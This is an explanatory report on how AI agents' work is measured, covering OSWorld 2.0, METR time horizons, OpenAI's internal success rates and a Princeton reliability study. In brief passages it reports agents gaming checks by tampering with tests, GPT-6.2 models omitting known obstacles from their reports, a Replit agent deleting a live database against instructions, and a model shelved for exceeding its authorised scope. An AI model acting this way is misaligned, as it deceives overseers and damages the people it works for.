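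Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds the receipts among the user's emails, matches them to bank charges and recovers the employee's details from an old report. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

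When the agent stops, the evaluation checks the result against a list of requirements, about 27 per task on average. The partial score is the average share of credit the agent earns per task. The binary score, which the test's makers treat as the main one, is the percentage of tasks on which the agent earns full credit. For example, an agent that earns full credit on two of ten tasks and 40% on each of the other eight has a binary score of 20% and a partial score of 52%.

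In the June 2026 results, Opus 4.8 did best, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, so it earned an average of about 43% of the credit on tasks it failed to finish. The models' ranking can depend on which score is used. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

Which score an employer should care about depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. If a clerk checks an expense claim before it is submitted, a draft with the right receipts and the wrong total may save her time, though she won't know in advance that the total is wrong. The same draft is worse than no draft if the agent submits the claim itself.

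Agents usually failed because they forgot conditions the user had set, missed an email that arrived halfway through the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. They seldom failed because they couldn't click the right button. Recovering from errors and repairing them made up at most 7% of any model's activity in the analysis. Some agents also caused damage while working. One uploaded a software project as instructed but left a secret access key in the files.

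The distinction between partial credit and finished tasks also matters for other tests. OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *RSIAgent* (2026) scores a subset of 67 of these tasks both ways. A partial-credit score of 59.3% would mean something quite different from finishing 59.3% of the tasks.

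### Two rejected research papers

For some work, nobody can write a useful list of requirements in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on original research. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

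Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, powerful processors for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as if it had been submitted to a conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the team's 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

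The authors rejected both papers anyway, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

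The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. Its comments included many of the problems that the human authors later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to go back and try a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. NeurIPS's standards are hard for people to meet too. Its decisions also vary by committee. When the organisers had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

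The agents' papers were not borderline cases, so I don't think these problems change the verdict on them. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore unlikely to be specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, although newer models might do better.

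Most paid work is very different from producing a NeurIPS paper, but much of it also requires someone to notice that an approach isn't working while there is still time to change it.

### Work outside the tests

GDPval's most obvious omission is physical work, which it excludes even within the occupations it covers. An occupation could qualify even if up to 40% of its tasks were not digital. An agent could therefore do well on every GDPval task for a job and still be unable to do the whole job.

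The benchmarks also mostly leave out dealings with other people. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication or on knowledge that nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, because it involves talking to the client, and project management, because it involves a team. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user who can answer questions, but asking the user is a central difficulty in only six of its 108 tasks.

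Nobody is responsible for the result in any of these tests. GDPval's win rate counts a dangerously wrong diagnosis as one loss, the same as an ugly slide. An employer who hires an accountant is paying partly for someone to take responsibility for the accounts, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists responsibility among the things people will continue to bring to work.

Goals also change during real work. A client who sees the first version of an advertisement may decide that it should be funnier, or that the company needs a website instead. In ten *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working, but the correct result is fixed in advance.

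Jobs also change over time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. An agent could conceivably complete all 240 of the 2025 projects and still struggle with what clients want in 2027. Mazeika and colleagues think this unlikely, because an AI that could do all of today's remote work without special preparation for the test would probably also be able to learn new jobs. Nobody could test this as of July 2026, because the best agent completed only 15.8% of the projects.

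## How success falls as tasks get longer

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, has measured since 2025 how long a job has to be before an agent becomes unlikely to finish it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't show this. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's chart of these horizons is probably the most famous evidence that AI is improving exponentially.

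An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not the agent's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary average. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average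 is two and a half.

The agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Using the logarithm makes every doubling of length an equal step, whether from five minutes to ten or from four hours to eight. On a task of length t, the predicted success rate is:

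P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)

Here T50 is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives 50% when t equals T50, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which it gives 80%.

Both horizons come from a fitted curve, so an agent's actual success rate on tasks of that length can differ from the rate the curve predicts. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. METR estimated its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes, because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours and those failures lowered the curve.

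The people that METR times are also new to each task. A colleague who already knew the project might finish much sooner, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

An agent can sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring software without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test meant to check its work. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose an agent attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if METR throws those runs out. The choice of rule could therefore put the agent's 50% horizon above or below eight hours. An employer would want cheating counted as failure, since work that only appears finished is worse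 than an honest failure.

### How far to trust the chart

According to estimates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. The estimate rose to four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

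The last of these figures is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that would show its limits. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, a METR researcher. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. METR had timings of people for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered recent horizons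 by up to 20%.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

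This makes sense, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the time between doublings unchanged. An error that grows with task length would distort that time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the measured trend would be slower than the real one.

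### The November 2026 update

METR tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article also says that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 110 days (3.6 months). METR's January collection gave doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so the new figure does not indicate a slowdown.

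The agents did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Judging how bad that result is requires knowing how many human researchers' designs the same staff would have considered useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

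Training may explain some of the difference. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It might take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts could still disagree. The two rejected NeurIPS papers had a similar weakness. The agents could do the engineering but failed to notice that their approach was poor.

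A working-week horizon therefore covers clearly specified tasks that a computer can mark. It is also a 50% horizon, meaning the agent succeeds at about half of tasks that long, which is of limited use to an accounts department that wants nearly every invoice to be right.

### A constant chance of failure

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for estimating the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon.

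Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If half of its attempts survive the first hour, half of those will survive the second, which leaves a quarter. An eighth will survive three hours. The chance of completing a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 2^(-t / T50)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. To find the longest task that an agent can complete with probability p, set S(t) equal to p and take logarithms:

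t = T50 × log2(1 / p)

For 80% success, log2(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Under this model, high reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks, because the agent has to get through the whole task with almost no chance of a fatal mistake.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 provide a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older tasks, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Ord's model would put them much closer together:

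| Success rate | Horizon if failure is constant | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | not reported |
| 99% | 4 min | not reported |

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was 0.09 of its 50% horizon, not the 0.32 that the constant-failure model predicts. On a 27-minute task, that model predicts a failure rate of about 6%, but the rate on METR's curve is 20%.

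Extending METR's own curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it is far outside the range where two fitted points are useful. But depending on the shape of the curve, an employer who wanted 99% reliability could get a horizon of four minutes or seven seconds from the same 50% horizon.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. METR's range for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, and at the low end the ratio would be about a quarter, not far from Ord's third. Agents' behavior when they repeat a task is better evidence against a single failure rate.

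### Why one failure rate isn't enough

On the older tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ord's model, applied to each task separately, predicts that GPT-5 had between a 40% and a 63% chance of success on every one of those tasks. It would then succeed in all six attempts at a task at most 7% of the time, far less than the observed third. Some two-hour tasks are easy for a particular model and others are beyond it, so length is only part of what makes a task difficult.

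Mixing easy and hard tasks also flattens the curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes. With a single failure rate and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be about 38 minutes. The curve is flatter because the agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short and still completes many of the easy ones when they are long.

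This helps an employer who can tell the two kinds apart. If the accounts department finds that its agent handles typed invoices well and scanned ones badly, it can hand over only the typed ones and get far more dependable results than the average suggests. If nobody can tell in advance which tasks are hard for the agent, the department can only rely on the average. Repeating a task would help with the mixed third but not with the third that GPT-5 always failed, though the variation between runs also causes other problems.

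The model also assumes that a mistake is final. But an agent that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error message and fix it, so an early mistake may only delay it. If an agent always corrected the same share of its mistakes, the model would still work, with a longer half-life. But the chance of recovery varies, because tests may catch a coding error within seconds, whereas an agent can't take back an email it sent to the wrong supplier.

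METR's tasks are probably easier for agents than real work in this respect. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. Few of them punish mistakes severely, and none involves working with other agents. Witkin is right that a horizon measured on such tasks can't be carried over to work where one mistake does lasting damage. But he goes too far in concluding that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers, because a sustained rise from seconds to hours on any demanding work is some evidence.

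### When mistakes breed more mistakes

Recovery makes long tasks easier than Ord's model implies, but earlier mistakes can make them harder. Sinha and co-authors (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the plan for a long task, to separate failures to plan from failures to carry out a plan. Each model received a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, it had to look up the specified words and add their numbers to a running total.

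None of this requires knowledge or ingenuity. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate on later turns. When the researchers put more mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

The title refers to how a small gain in accuracy on a short test can look like a sign that progress is running out, yet let an agent do much longer jobs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from an error, has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point can therefore make the jobs an agent can do ten times as long. This assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it didn't for models that don't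 reason first.

Adding numbers is a narrow test, since the hard part of real work is often deciding what to do next. The result is still relevant to anyone running an agent for hours. A harness that corrects early errors, such as a misread delivery note, could help more than a better plan.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

METR's tasks come from outside the companies that build the models. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its own researchers' agents were doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete a task without help, grouped by how long the work would have taken a person:

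| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest, but they rose quickly. They also fall more slowly with task length than they would if the chance of failure were constant throughout a task. In that case, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI's agents achieved 35%. As with METR's tasks, much of the difficulty seems to come from something other than length.

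Some of the drop in success comes from the kind of work involved. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, in which a model learns from data, but 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories of work from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

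The average therefore depends heavily on which tasks people give the agents. If half of a team's tasks were monitoring and half were writing that software, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If three-quarters were monitoring, the same agents would succeed about 66% of the time.

TechRadar also reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

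### Naam's comparison

The technology writer and investor Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that figures like OpenAI's show the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. He looks at 80% success instead of 50%, and calculates that agents inside OpenAI reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, and Naam puts the figure there at about nine minutes.

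He compares these with the horizons people would expect from the benchmarks. METR had not measured every new model, so he starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending that pattern to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their real ones.

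Naam's OpenAI figure is higher than the company's raw data would give because he adjusts for tasks that failed when a researcher made an ambiguous or impossible request, or when a tool broke. The size of this adjustment has a large effect on the 80% horizon. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under Ord's model, that would cut its apparent 80% horizon by almost three-quarters. Naam says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

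Even METR would expect a large gap. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR times. A job that takes a METR contractor five hours might take an OpenAI researcher 30 minutes, so an agent that could do it would have a longer horizon when measured by the contractor's time than by the researcher's. Dividing Naam's two ratios by ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it. These effects could plausibly account for the remainder, and METR never claimed that an eight-hour horizon meant an agent could do a professional's day of work. Naam's figures are therefore a good argument against using METR's horizons as a guide to office work, but a weaker one against the horizons themselves.

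Naam also claims that between June and October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, agents could improve exponentially on benchmarks and still take much longer to become reliable at real work.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. This estimate places each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter group and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer one, and draws METR's kind of curve through the two results. The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

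So the slow growth Naam found appears at the 80% success rate but largely disappears at 50%. The 80% figures here are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they lie far outside the two to eight hours that the data cover. If OpenAI's agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have hardly changed. Naam had fuller data, with results by month and task length, so his estimate deserves more weight than this one. METR's tests have shown similar growth at both success rates. If growth differs in real work, agents are learning to do longer jobs some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

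Another possible explanation is that researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, even if it would take a person the same time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate. A researcher who used to ask for a simple two-hour chart might now ask for a two-hour repair to a system that nobody understands. The success rate could then stay level while the agents got much better.

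The bias could also run the other way. Researchers may learn what agents are good at and stop asking for anything else, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI's figures alone can't show which effect is larger. To find out, someone would have to give each new model the same set of real tasks and keep those tasks out of its training data.

Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam used the same index to estimate how long a task those two should be able to manage.

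## Inconsistent results and errors that users cannot foresee

Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose an accounts department tries two agents that each get 80% of invoices right. One always gets the same 80% right and the other 20% wrong. The second agent has an 80% chance of getting any invoice right each time it processes it, so it might approve a bill on Monday and query the same bill on Tuesday.

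An agent that fails on the same invoices every time is usually more useful than one that could get any invoice wrong, because a clerk can learn which invoices not to give it. Retrying an invoice helps only if the agent's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

Researchers use two measures to capture this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a probability p of completing a task, and each attempt is independent, then:

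pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The agent's score is the average over all the tasks. Outcome consistency, a third measure, is the average of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. It is 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it has a 50% chance of success on every task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
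| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and let automated tests pick the version that works. Pass^k is better for refund requests, where every attempt takes effect and five customers with the same claim should get the same answer. Real agents fall between the two agents in the table, as GPT-5 did on METR's two-hour tasks.

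### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. The Princeton University researchers took their idea of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance isn't enough. Aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

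They divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing. Robustness is how well it copes when a tool breaks, data arrives in a different format or a user rewords the request. Predictability is how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

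OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or anything later. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a larger test whose questions can require web searches, calculations and reading files. They also attempted τ-bench, in which the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer who might want to change a booking or get a refund. Software then checks whether the airline's database ended up as it should.

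Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, but some variation remained, for instance because rounding in the calculations can depend on how busy the server is. They then repeated the tasks under worse conditions. They had GPT-4o reword the instructions in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In another trial, each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout. The researchers also changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

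In models released over slightly more than two years, accuracy improved a great deal but overall reliability only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more in their behaviour because they can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

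Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online leaderboard for the study, listed outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87 in November 2026. These scores are probably somewhat too high. With only five attempts, an erratic agent will sometimes succeed every time by luck and appear consistent. The erratic agent in the table would average about 0.49 over five-attempt tests, above its true score of 0.36.

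Rewording requests often hurt agents' performance, while broken tools did surprisingly little damage. The top-ranked agent on the leaderboard kept only 84% of its accuracy when users' instructions were less tidy. GPT-4o may have accidentally changed the meaning of some requests when rewording them, which would make agents look more fragile than they are. The losses were worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can send the agent on a completely different web search. An airline agent has fewer possible actions, so a misreading is less likely to compound.

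### Confidence that doesn't point to the errors

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should succeed on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. Researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

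An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices, gets 80 right and gives each one 80% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but a clerk checking the work can't tell which 20 to correct. If the agent had given 95% to the invoices it got right and 30% to those it got wrong, the clerk could have gone straight to the errors.

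Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench from a very low level but did not improve on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones. For most models, keeping only the results with the highest confidence was no better than keeping results at random. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest discrimination.

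The most accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeded on 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.54 for discrimination. Its overall predictability score was 0.81. That score is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent with the same success rate that gave 80% confidence on every task would have scored 0.84. So this agent's ratings were less useful than repeating a single number, although nobody would know the right number before the test.

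Rabanser and colleagues describe how such an error cost an Air Canada customer money. The airline's chatbot told him that he could fly to a family funeral on a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, but nothing in the answer suggested it might be wrong. When the airline refused the refund, he took it to a tribunal, which held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told him.

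There may be better ways to find errors than asking the agent how confident it is. Another model could review its work, though this adds cost and delay. A firm could also run the agent twice and compare the results, since two conflicting totals for one invoice can't both be right. This would catch some mistakes if the agent's answers vary between runs, but none if it repeats the same mistakes every time.

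### How far to trust the small gains

The customer-service results rest on only 26 tasks, so each task counts for almost 4% of an agent's accuracy. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Dropping the faulty tasks made agents look much better calibrated, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Some of the unreliability measured in older tests may therefore have come from errors in the tests.

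The first version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, even if the agent had succeeded four times out of five. Some agents had also found GAIA's answers online. The researchers fixed the formula, blocked the common sites that host the answers and tested newer models, and the general trend remained.

A bigger limitation is that the study used only one harness for each set of tasks. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on research papers, points out that developers improve reliability mainly through the harness, by adding retries, fallbacks and steps that need a person's approval. The study therefore can't show how reliable a carefully engineered product would be, only that newer models still need such engineering.

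The overall reliability score is the least convincing part of the study. It gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness, a choice the researchers acknowledge is subjective. They did choose their measures before running the experiments, so they are less likely to have picked ones that would support their conclusion. But most agents were already close to the maximum for robustness, so a third of the score had little room to rise.

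The scale also makes the gains in reliability look smaller. The last-ranked agent on the leaderboard completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the first-ranked agent completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. The last-ranked agent is only 0.31 short of perfect reliability, and the first-ranked agent closes 58% of that gap, compared with 70% of the equivalent gap in accuracy. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but by much less than the raw scores suggest. The last-ranked agent scores 0.69 even though it fails five tasks in six, which is another good reason to look at the separate measures instead.

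In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. If the trend they had measured continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. This is a reasonable guess, but they hadn't measured it.

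### Would better models solve the problem anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues disagree with people who think that reliability is just capability, and that developers should therefore keep making models more capable. They argue that the two are the same only at the limit of perfect accuracy, where an agent would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully express complete confidence every time, and that current agents are far from this limit.

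That reply goes too far on consistency, because high accuracy leaves little room for erratic results, even if it is short of perfect. An agent with 80% average success can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but at 99% the lowest possible value is 0.96. An agent with 99% average success would also have at least a 95% chance of succeeding five times in a row on a random task.

Higher accuracy makes an agent's errors rarer but no easier to find. Finding them depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A 99% accurate agent that handles 10,000 invoices a year will get 100 wrong, and it may give those 100 the same confidence as the rest. A clerk would then have to check all 10,000 to find them.

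Rabanser and colleagues think that agents doing high-stakes work without supervision would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before unpredictable errors stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this. In an accounts department that handles 10,000 invoices a year, that accuracy would mean between ten wrong invoices a year and one every ten years. A firm with small invoices might accept 99% if the worst likely mistake is paying for two chairs that were never delivered.

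### Why severity needs its own score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a severe failure. They compare two file-management agents, each with an 80% success rate. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. In a similar case in 2025, a programming agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

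To score safety, they had GPT-4o look for broken rules in the record of each task and rate how serious they were. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The safety score is then:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Newer models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations on τ-bench were financial errors, such as refunding too much or charging the wrong amount.

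This score is still an average, so an agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four low-severity ones. An airline could tolerate four small mistakes more easily than one leak of a customer's personal data. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, and those figures are more useful to anyone deciding whether to use an agent.

Small tests also tend to miss rare but serious failures. If an agent attempts 26 tasks five times each, a failure that happens once in every 1,000 attempts has only about a 12% chance of appearing in those 130 attempts. A firm can reduce the possible damage without knowing how likely a failure is, for instance by having the harness block payments above a certain amount.

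### When 90% is good enough

An agent that gets 90% of invoices right could save a clerk time if she reviews its work before anyone pays. This kind of use, called augmentation, helps explain why programmers adopted coding assistants long before those assistants were dependable. Under automation, the agent makes the payments itself, and one in ten is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the same agent can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement. Augmentation still depends on the clerk noticing the errors and checking the work faster than she could do it herself.

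Good discrimination would let a clerk check only some of the agent's work. Suppose the agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong, and the clerk has time to check the 300 with the lowest confidence ratings. If 90 of the errors are among them, only ten get through. If the ratings are worthless, she will find about 30 errors and miss about 70. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, but a firm might accept the first and reject the second.

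People who review an agent's work also need an accurate account of what it did. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model's release in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI then briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

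GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. But OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If an agent couldn't open a delivery note and left that out of its summary, a clerk who read only the summary would have no reason to check for missing chairs.

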